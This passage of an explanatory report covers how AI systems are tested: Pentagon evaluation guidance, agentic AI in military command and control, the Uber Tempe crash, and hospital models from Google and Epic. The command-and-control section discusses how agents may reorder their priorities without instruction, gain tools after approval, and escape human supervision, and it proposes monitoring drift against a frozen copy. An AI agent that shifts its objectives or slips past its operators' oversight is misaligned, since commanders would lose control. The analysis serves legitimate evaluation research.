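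The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes traditional comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI components, partly because outputs are unpredictable and small changes to an input can matter. It recommends involving testers from the start, writing requirements that a practical test can check, and using mathematical proofs alongside physical tests. It, too, leaves most of generative AI to a later edition. In September 2025 the department completed another guidebook, this one on autonomous systems.

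Government testers can't always use the methods that AI researchers develop. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) attributes this to the separation between the organisations that build AI systems and the government organisations that test them. White-box methods, for instance, are of little use to a tester with only black-box access.

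Less than six months after the manual took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office that wrote it. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cited an internal review that had found redundant and non-essential functions. The order reduced the staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could get weapons into service faster but risked losing an independent check.

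The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the reorganisation in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Scanlon (2026), reporting on the review in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, wrote that the staff cuts meant weapons were reaching troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in areas such as effectiveness and survivability. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that in August 2026 the Pentagon also stopped publishing its weapons testing reports. The Pentagon argued that cutting the test office would save money, and critics warned of costly mistakes.

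A separate GAO review covered the office that has overseen responsible use of military AI since 2022. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026.

The findings about the operational test office concern weapons in general, and the Air Force has its own organisations to conduct flight tests. But the National Academies committee had already judged that the office lacked the resources and expertise to carry out its plans for AI. Halving its staff is unlikely to have helped, and without public reports outsiders will find it harder to tell whether the new manual works.

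### Eight assumptions about the system under test

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer options to commanders. An agent works towards a goal in several steps, choosing tools and sources of information as it goes. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing, but the 2024 manual does not cover language models, which such agents usually run on.

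*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines whether existing methods could support such a promise. Command and control is the work of directing forces, from setting a mission's aims to adjusting orders as events unfold. The researchers extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and worked out what each practice assumes about the system being tested. They also interviewed about a dozen experts. They identified eight assumptions, all of which are less reliable for AI agents.

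| Group | What testers assume | Why an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each one | It puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| Specifiability | They can specify the inputs in advance | It chooses which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The connected tools and systems are known and fixed | It may gain tools or other agents after approval |
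| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same behaviour | Each step affects the next, and memory can link one trial to another |
| Stability | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Its memory changes while its software stays the same |
| Stability | Its objective stays fixed | It can reorder its priorities without an instruction |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification fixes in advance |
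| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It works quickly, changes over time and delegates tasks |

In one of their invented scenarios, which involves two of these assumptions, an agent maintains a shared picture of the ships and aircraft around a group of warships. It combines radar, airborne surveillance, sonar and allied reports, decides which source to consult when information is missing, and carries the picture over from one watch of officers to the next.

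The established procedures assume that testers can specify the inputs. Testers might run the same exercise with and without radar jamming to learn how jamming affects the picture. A conventional system would use the same sensors both times, but the agent may turn to allied reports when the radar is jammed. If the picture gets worse, the testers don't know whether the jamming damaged the data or the agent chose a poor substitute. The agent also decides what information is missing, so it may not look for a ship if nothing in its existing information suggests one is there. Recording the source and time of every input would help testers separate these explanations afterwards, but they still wouldn't control the inputs beforehand.

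Suppose the agent passes its test and goes to sea. On the first watch it detects a slow vessel by radar, infers that it is a fishing boat, and stores both the radar track and the inference. The next officer can't tell which entry was observed and which was inferred. After a week the agent's output depends on many such entries, none of which existed during the test. Its software and version number haven't changed, so the usual rules don't require a retest, although the old results may no longer apply.

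Testers could clear the memory to restore the tested state, but the next watch would then lose the continuity the agent was meant to provide. Richard and colleagues discuss keeping a frozen copy of the agent as tested, giving it a sample of the live inputs and comparing its behaviour with that of the agent at sea. A growing difference would be a reason to test again, though it wouldn't show which agent was right.

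The composability problem appears when several agents share a task. One agent may produce a workable supply plan and another a sound strike plan, but the two plans may put the same unit in different places. Testing each agent separately would not reveal the conflict.

Supervisability is hard even to measure. If officers approve nearly every recommendation, the system may be very reliable or the officers may have stopped checking. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why, but they leave a full assessment of human supervision to later research.

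They deduce most of their argument from how agents work and how the documents describe testing. They ran no trials of military agents, and they acknowledge that classified programmes or informal practice may already cover some of the gaps. The scenarios therefore show how a test could mislead, but not how often it would.

### Whether the old procedures can be adapted

In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, called for "an entirely new type" of testing. The National Academies committee cited that conclusion, but also held that the basic principles of systems engineering apply to AI as much as to aircraft. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the Air Force can keep written requirements, realistic trials and independent judges while no longer dividing testing into separate phases or expecting it to end.

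Adapting established test procedures looks most practical for models that do one defined job, such as recognising vehicles. The 2024 manual takes this approach, adding withheld data and continued testing to a familiar structure. The procedures need even less change for AI that follows hand-written rules, which the Department of Defense guidebook treats as "just software". CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also recommended that testers revise their metrics during a project, because a good technical score may not mean good performance in operations. It recommended that safety rules for tests reflect the different risk to life when an aircraft has no crew.

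Richard and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't support a broad claim that a whole agent system will behave acceptably. They think testers may be able to support narrower claims if newer methods mature. For example, testers might show that an agent works in one defined role, that other software blocks certain actions unless an officer authorises them, or that results vary between runs only within measured limits. The evidence would have an expiry date, and commanders would have to keep renewing the decision to use the system.

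This is a large change for equipment but less strange for people, since staff officers also choose their sources, remember earlier watches and sometimes misread an order. Armed forces manage this through training, repeated exercises and limits on authority, and they don't treat one successful exercise as permanent proof of competence. The comparison is limited because copies of one model can repeat the same mistake on many ships at once.

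The narrower claims depend on stating in advance where and how the agent will operate. Richard and colleagues take this idea from self-driving cars, whose developers can specify road types, weather and speeds. They expect it to be harder to apply in war, where conditions are more difficult to specify and an enemy is trying to make the system fail.

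## Self-driving cars: testing for rare events on real roads

Developers limit the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a self-driving car may operate. Engineers call these limits the car's operational design domain. In early 2018, Uber's self-driving unit tested cars around Tempe, Arizona, on roads it had mapped in advance, at up to 45 mph, by day and night, but not on highways or in heavy rain. Even within such limits, the most serious failures are rare, and testing on public roads puts at risk people who never agreed to take part.

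### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car, a modified Volvo, had radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software detected objects, classified them and predicted their paths. The system reported no sensor faults on the trip, and radar detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet away.

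| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
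| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Every time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. One position doesn't give a direction of travel, so the software kept treating a walking woman as a stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to build a new history, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. To predict that someone would cross the road away from a crosswalk, the software had to observe that person's movement while continuing to classify them as a pedestrian, but it never classified the woman as one.

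Uber knew that people cross roads outside crosswalks. Its operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber trained the operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which stepped out where there was no crosswalk. But its engineers had not included crossing outside a crosswalk among the goals that the software could assign to a pedestrian.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for a full second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. After the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision entirely. It no longer could, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently. Volvo's emergency braking might have helped, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes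 had no way to rank conflicting commands.

That left the operator to prevent the crash. Uber expected the operator to watch the road with hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Instead, the operator was streaming a video on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including five of the last six seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

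The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also cited research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation, especially when it rarely fails. Uber had made the task harder about five months earlier by cutting the crew from two people to one. Supervisors rarely reviewed video from the operator-facing cameras, although checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes, along with Arizona's weak supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

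Uber had a technical or operational reason for each of these choices, but together they left one distracted person as the only effective protection against a situation the company had foreseen.

### Why road mileage alone cannot settle safety

Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If each trip covered the full 11.2-mile loop, they drove about 560,000 miles, which provides very little evidence about how often the cars would be involved in fatal crashes.

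Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles a fleet would need. Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile and each mile carries the same independent risk. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If that chance is only 5%, a death-free record of *n* miles is good evidence that the true rate is lower than *r*. Solving for *n* gives:

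e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

The death rate for human drivers in the United States was about 1.09 per 100 million miles at the time. Dividing 3 by that rate gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles.

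Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. The same hundred cars would need 228 years to drive 5 billion miles. If they were 20% safer, they would cause about 44 deaths over that distance, compared with about 55 for human drivers. Random variation could easily shift the count of 44 by ten either way, so the company would still have only about a 50% chance of demonstrating the improvement.

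Kalra and Paddock concluded that demonstrating safety would take hundreds of millions of test miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, so developers could not do it before release by test-driving alone. According to Automotive Fleet's *New Testing Methods Urged for Self-Driving Cars*, Paddock added that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions. By the rule above, 10 million miles without a death would rule out only death rates more than about 27 times the human rate. Human drivers would cover that distance without a death about nine times in ten.

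The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the company in this example updates its software every month, each version drives about 1.8 million miles, less than 1% of the 275 million. The company can add the versions' miles together only if it has other reasons to believe that each update is at least as safe as the one before, and retraining does not guarantee that.

One of Uber's repairs after the crash, removing the one-second delay, was hard to test. Without the delay, the car responds sooner to real emergencies, but it could also brake suddenly for imaginary ones, and a driver behind might not stop in time. Uber shortened the delay in steps and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and a car at 45 mph has to judge objects from further away. Uber's earlier miles at 45 mph were driven with the delay in place, so its testing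 did not cover the new software at that speed.

### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are far more common than deaths, so a comparison based on crashes needs fewer miles. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) estimated from Kalra and Paddock's graph that a million miles would be enough. A hundred cars could drive that in a year at 10,000 miles each. Bishop argued that driverless cars would still have seat belts, airbags and other features that stop a crash from becoming fatal.

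That argument is weaker for pedestrians than for passengers, because pedestrians aren't protected by airbags. It also depends on driverless cars having roughly the same mix of crashes as human drivers. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents in automated mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Two were vandalism, and in the other two the test car hit a bent post and a parked car. None of these incidents suggested that the cars might fail to recognise a person crossing the road.

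It isn't obvious whether to count the 33 rear-end crashes. A total that includes them partly reflects how other people drive, but leaving them out could hide a fault in the automated car, since a car that brakes for no reason will be hit from behind more often. An analyst can report both totals, or check whether the automated car braked unusually before each crash.

Thomas (2016) replied to Bishop that the comparison holds only if both fleets drive in the same range and frequency of conditions. If they don't, this is another case of distribution shift, which can bias the result in either direction. Suppose human drivers have one crash per million miles on motorways and five on city streets, and drive equally far on each, for an average of three. A driverless fleet that drives only in the city and has four crashes per million miles looks a third worse than the average human driver, but is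 20% better than humans on the same streets. A fleet that drives only on motorways and has two crashes per million miles looks a third better than average, but crashes twice as often as humans on motorways.

Analysts can answer Thomas's objection by comparing the fleet with human drivers in the same city, on the same types of road and at the same times of day. This makes the samples smaller and requires human mileage broken down in the same way. Crash reporting also differs, because people often don't report a scraped bumper, while an automated car's sensors may record every contact. A raw count can therefore make the automated fleet look worse than it is. Counting only crashes with injuries for both groups makes the figures more comparable, but these crashes are rarer, so the required mileage goes up again.

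### Simulation, closed tracks and recorded drives

Developers can create rare situations instead of waiting for them to happen. After the Tempe crash, Volvo simulated how its standard emergency braking would have responded, using 20 versions of the woman's walk across the road with different speeds and angles. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to get across, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

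Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Uber's car had failed to recognise her, so the result mostly shows what braking could achieve once a car had recognised her.

Physical tests help to check such an assumption. Euro NCAP, a car safety programme, had found that a related Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided an adult pedestrian at speeds up to 37 mph, but Uber's car was travelling at about 44 mph. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, came closer to the conditions of the crash by driving the same model at that speed on a closed track, towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either stopped in time or slowed significantly. Real sensors had to detect a physical object in this test, although a dummy on an empty track is easier to arrange than a person on a busy road.

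To check a simulator, engineers run some scenarios both on a track and in the simulator. They compare when the sensors detect an obstacle, when the brakes engage and where the car stops. If the differences are small, they have reason to trust the simulator for cases in between, such as a pedestrian walking at a speed between two they tested. A good match on a dry track is little evidence that the simulator accurately reproduces spray from a lorry or low sun in the cameras.

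Recorded drives supply more realistic sensor data than simulation does. Engineers can replay a recording to new software and see whether it detects a cyclist sooner than the old version did. This works well for testing recognition but less well for testing driving decisions. If the new software braked earlier, the car would be somewhere else a second later, and the recording doesn't contain what its sensors would have measured from there. The engineers then have to simulate the rest, including how other people would have reacted.

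Uber simulated the Tempe crash using its software from September 2018. This version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time to avoid hitting her. By then, Uber had changed the software so that it could predict pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk and no longer discarded an object's history when reclassifying it. The simulation is therefore a useful regression test, but it is weak evidence of how the software would handle situations that developers haven't anticipated.

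### Scenario libraries

Developers and regulators collect scenarios so that they don't have to rely on the crashes they happen to know about. A scenario might be "a person crosses from the left, away from a crosswalk", with variables such as walking speed, angle, lighting and the car's speed. Choosing a value for each variable produces a test that developers can run in a simulator or on a track. Just six variables with ten values each give a million tests, so even in simulation, developers usually have to sample them or search for the dangerous combinations.

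By 2020 several countries had projects to build libraries of test scenarios. *Certification of AVs* (Balcombe, 2020) lists PEGASUS in Germany, MUSICC in Britain and MOSAR in France, among others. According to the slides, the hope is that a system with good results across enough known scenarios will also react effectively in unknown ones. That is plausible when an unknown scenario combines familiar elements in a new way, but much less certain when it involves a type of behaviour that the library leaves out, as Uber's design had left out pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

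Governments' test lists serve different purposes. The French transport directorate DGITM (2025) recommended testing every system on about ten essential scenarios, and matched families of scenarios to audits, simulation, track tests or road tests. It also wanted new scenarios to be drawn from experience of live driving. A Chinese method summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, has 398 criteria across 12 driving tasks for checking that an automated car obeys traffic rules. A car could meet all of them and still respond badly when other people break the rules, as the pedestrian did in Tempe.

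### Staged release

When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters at up to 25 mph, with two people in the car. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and a camera system sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. In a staged release, a company starts with restrictions like these and relaxes them as it gathers evidence.

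Grazebrook (2016), an Airbus engineer writing on the same mailing list as Bishop, asked why companies should run test cars at all, since realistic road tests might endanger the public as much as a gradual, well-monitored release, which would at least transport passengers. The usual reply is that a test car has a trained operator, but the Tempe crash showed that this safeguard depends on how well the company supervises its operators.

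Even when a company deploys self-driving cars in stages, a million miles without a death rules out only fatality rates above about 275 times the human rate. Waiting for fatal crashes before tightening the limits would also be too late, so the company has to judge each stage on more frequent events, such as minor crashes, near misses and operator takeovers.

### The safety case

Since no single test is enough, the developer has to explain how the different kinds of evidence fit together. A briefing by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), describes a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The developer starts with a broad claim, divides it into narrower ones, and attaches evidence to each.

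Suppose Uber had written one for its Tempe tests. The broad claim might have been that a test car posed no unreasonable risk to pedestrians, with three narrower claims beneath it:

- The software recognises pedestrians and avoids them.
- If the software fails, the operator intervenes in time.
- If both fail, emergency braking makes the impact less severe.

An assessor would have found no support for the first claim as it applied to people crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator cameras could have supplied evidence for the second, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. The third was false, because Uber had disabled Volvo's system and its own software did not brake hard when braking could only soften an impact.

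This is easy to see in hindsight. Uber could also have offered its training manual as evidence for the second claim, and the argument would have looked complete. A safety case needs somebody independent to ask whether the evidence supports the claim, and it needs the company to look for situations in which it doesn't.

### The United Nations rules of 2026

Safety cases are now part of international vehicle regulation. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). An earlier regulation, in force since 2021, covered only systems that keep a car in its lane. Under the new rules, an automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and its manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

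Manufacturers must provide evidence from simulation, tracks and real roads, and run an audited safety management system, which Uber lacked in 2018. Cars must record safety-relevant data, much like the "black box" that Grazebrook suggested ten years earlier. Manufacturers must also monitor and report on performance after release, because some failures will appear only in service.

The rules contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the drafting group said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach suits systems with different designs and operating limits, and manufacturers could tune their cars to a fixed set of tests. It also makes assessment harder, because two assessors could read the same safety case and reach different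 conclusions.

The assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. They choose scenarios based on the system's design, operational design domain and safety case. GlobalAutoRegs notes that these scenarios may lie inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it. A test outside the domain might check what the car does when heavy rain starts on a route approved for dry weather. Some confirmatory tests can be virtual, provided the simulator can represent the scenario.

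According to rFpro's *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, the draft required manufacturers to document their simulators' assumptions, limits, sources of uncertainty and estimated numerical error, and to explain any gap between simulated and real results. rFpro sells simulation software, so it has an interest in the subject. These duties would cover an assumption like Volvo's that sensors are ideal. Even after a manufacturer explains a gap, an assessor still has to decide whether it is small enough to accept.

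The standard of a competent driver gives testers a partial oracle. They can estimate when an attentive person would notice the danger in a given scenario and how hard that person would brake, as the NTSB did for Tempe, and then check whether the car does at least as well. The result depends on the reaction time they assume and where they think the person would be looking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 has on its agenda both assessment against a "competent and careful driver" and end-to-end systems, in which one model turns sensor data into driving commands. Testers of an end-to-end system may have no separate record of classifications and predicted paths like the one the NTSB used to explain the Tempe crash.

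The rules are set out in two legal texts, and neither applies everywhere yet. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States must adopt into their own law before it applies there. In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, asked the public whether the draft was feasible and compatible with American standards. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, governs vehicle approval in countries that belong to an older agreement. The United Nations (2026) opened a six-month period for objections on 30 July, so that regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027. China published its own mandatory standard the same day, and new types of vehicle must comply from 1 July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

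The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules on automated driving but cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). Regulators are already preparing amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission listed items that need more work in October 2026, including testing whether a safety case is suitable.

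Software updates remain contentious because fully approving each new model would be slow, but requiring no check would let a company replace the system that assessors had examined. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through the manufacturer's processes for data, development, testing and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal is a way to avoid needing AI test procedures for each product and a new approval for every model update. A company could then correct a dangerous fault quickly, but between audits the public would depend on the kind of internal discipline that failed in Tempe.

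## Hospital models: good results on stored data, different results in the clinic

A hospital that buys a model usually also gets a test result that the developer obtained on stored records from other hospitals. Someone has often removed the unusable images from those records, and, unlike in a clinic, no patients are waiting during the test. Google's eye-screening system and Epic's sepsis model both scored well on stored data. In use, Google's system often gave no answer, and Epic's missed most cases at one large hospital while flagging thousands of patients who didn't have sepsis.

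### An eye-screening system in eleven Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina. Early treatment of this condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can prevent blindness. Thai clinics screen for it by photographing the back of the eye. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes how screening worked before the clinics had Google's system. A nurse assessed each photograph and then sent it to an ophthalmologist. Most nurses felt able to spot the disease, but their skill varied, and the ophthalmologist's answer could take weeks. Google's model could grade a photograph within minutes.

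The model had done very well on stored photographs. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. It flagged 97% of the cases that needed referral (its sensitivity), against 74% for the programme's own graders, and correctly cleared 96% of the remaining cases (its specificity), against 98% for the graders. This was a better test than many models get, because the photographs came from the right country and the right kind of patient, but all of them were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge.

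Beede and colleagues then watched nurses use the system in eleven clinics and interviewed them. In the first six months the nurses submitted 1,838 images, and the system rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Google required high-quality images because the system could miss the disease in a bad photograph. The rejections frustrated some nurses, who could read some of these images themselves.

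Poor lighting caused much of the trouble. Pupils widen in the dark, which makes it easier to photograph the retina, but only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. Nurses could retake a blurred photograph, but every retake kept other patients waiting. On a slow connection, each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At one clinic the internet failed for two hours, and the nurses screened about 100 patients that day instead of 200.

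The rejected images also change what the accuracy figures mean. Suppose 1,000 patients come for screening, 100 of them need a specialist, and the system rejects 21% of each group. (Real patients have two eyes, and diseased eyes may be harder to photograph, so this is only a rough picture.)

| | Needs a specialist | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 77 | 28 | 105 |
| Cleared | 2 | 683 | 685 |
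| No grade | 21 | 189 | 210 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 100 patients who came and need a specialist, the model can grade 79, and it still finds 77 of them. It therefore finds about 97% of those it grades, but only 77% of all who need a specialist. The clinics' rule was to refer anyone whose photograph the system couldn't grade. That catches the 21 it couldn't grade, but it sends 315 people to a specialist in total, 210 of them because of a bad photograph.

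A referral could mean a day off work and a long trip to a hospital. At some clinics, nurses expected so many unnecessary trips that they discouraged patients from taking part. No test on stored images could have predicted the nurses' reaction, because it depended on how far patients had to travel.

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that Google changed the referral rule after talking to nurses and eye specialists. Under the new rule, a specialist would review an ungradable photograph alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel. The model itself was accurate in clinics. In a study of 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues (2022) found that it detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for specialists reading the same images, with nearly the same specificity. So most of the problems in the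 first clinics came from the rooms, the internet connections and the referral rule.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It can kill within days, and early treatment helps. In 2018 Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, released a model that computes a sepsis risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

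Epic told customers that the model's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Suppose two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and three patients without it score 7, 3 and 2. There are six ways to pair a patient with sepsis with a patient without it, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5.

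Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model* (2021). Across 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, they measured an AUC of 0.63. They then examined what would happen if the hospital sent an alert at a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
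|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The sensitivity was 33% (843 of 2,552) and the specificity was 83%. The positive predictive value matters more to a nurse receiving the alerts. It is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here was 12% (843 of 6,971). Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, and two thirds of the patients with sepsis would never have triggered an alert. Many of the correct alerts would also have been redundant, since only 183 of the 843 patients had not received timely antibiotics.

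Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from the way Epic built the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could raise a patient's score in response to the order. This looks like a successful prediction on stored data, but on a ward the alert arrives too late to be useful. The paper adds that Epic had compared the scores with outcome labels that were not based on clinical criteria. These labels were the test oracle, and they didn't match what a doctor would call sepsis.

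Buyers had little chance to discover any of this beforehand. The model was proprietary, Epic had published no independent test of it, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had not reviewed it.

Epic told reporters that the Michigan study was hypothetical and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. It also said that its customers' administrators could see the full formula and the inputs. Tuning does matter, but if it only means moving the alert threshold, it can't explain a low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more sepsis but also caused more false alarms. Customers could have seen from the formula that antibiotics were among the inputs, but a hospital would still have needed its own patients' records to learn how well the formula worked.

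*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs in other outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic's best figure was therefore reached in some tests, but a hospital could not assume that it would get the same result.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as trained on each hospital's own data to predict sepsis under a standard clinical definition. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, by Epic's count, and more than 100 organisations still used the original.

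Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, starting from the day each system switched to it. At each site, they found the score cutoff that would catch 60% of sepsis cases and then compared the results.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
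| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded from the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version of Epic's sepsis model outperformed the original everywhere it was tested. On the same visits, the original had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84, and at most 14% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The new version's AUCs roughly match the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported from its own tests.

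But the sites differ a great deal. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, perhaps far fewer. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flagged patients had sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth (1.8% of visits, against 6.4% at Oregon). This is why the review *Transforming sepsis management* recommends reporting sensitivity and positive predictive value at the thresholds hospitals use, along with the AUC.

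Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, because they are unreliable. The test therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour, without a blood count. These patients, shown in the last row of the table, made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's cases (60% of the remaining 70%). Counting them as missed may be harsh, since someone who arrives with obvious sepsis hardly needs a prediction, but a hospital planning its staffing should still know about these cases.

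Staff would have had to handle between 21 and 35 alerts for each one that correctly warned of sepsis within the next 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

### Local tests and silent trials

Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital test the model on its own patients, and the differences between the four sites support this. The simplest way is to run the model on the hospital's past records, which can show whether the AUC stays as high there and which threshold suits the local mix of patients. But past records can be misleading about when data became available. A blood result may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the sample, while the live system receives it an hour later.

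Many hospitals use predictive models without checking their accuracy on local data. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that about 65% of the American hospitals surveyed used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own data, a figure that includes checks of any quality.

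In a silent trial, the hospital connects the model to live records but hides its output from staff. A hospital that runs a sepsis model silently for three months can count how many alerts each ward would have received at two in the morning, and check whether they would have come before or after the doctor ordered antibiotics. It can also find broken data feeds, such as when the laboratory reports a value in a different unit. Because nobody sees the output, the model can't harm a patient or influence the diagnoses the hospital uses to score it.

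For the same reason, a silent trial can't show whether nurses would trust the alerts, ignore them after the first week, or drop something more urgent to answer them. A silent trial of the Thai system would have revealed the rejected photographs and slow uploads, because nurses would still have had to take and send the images. It would not have shown whether patients would travel, because no patient would have had to decide.

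It is also hard to run a model silently, without sending alerts, once a hospital depends on it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both the old and new versions silently at the four American health systems, but the hospitals were using the alerts to care for patients and couldn't switch them off. Instead, the old version kept running silently after the new one took over the alerts.

### When staff act on the output

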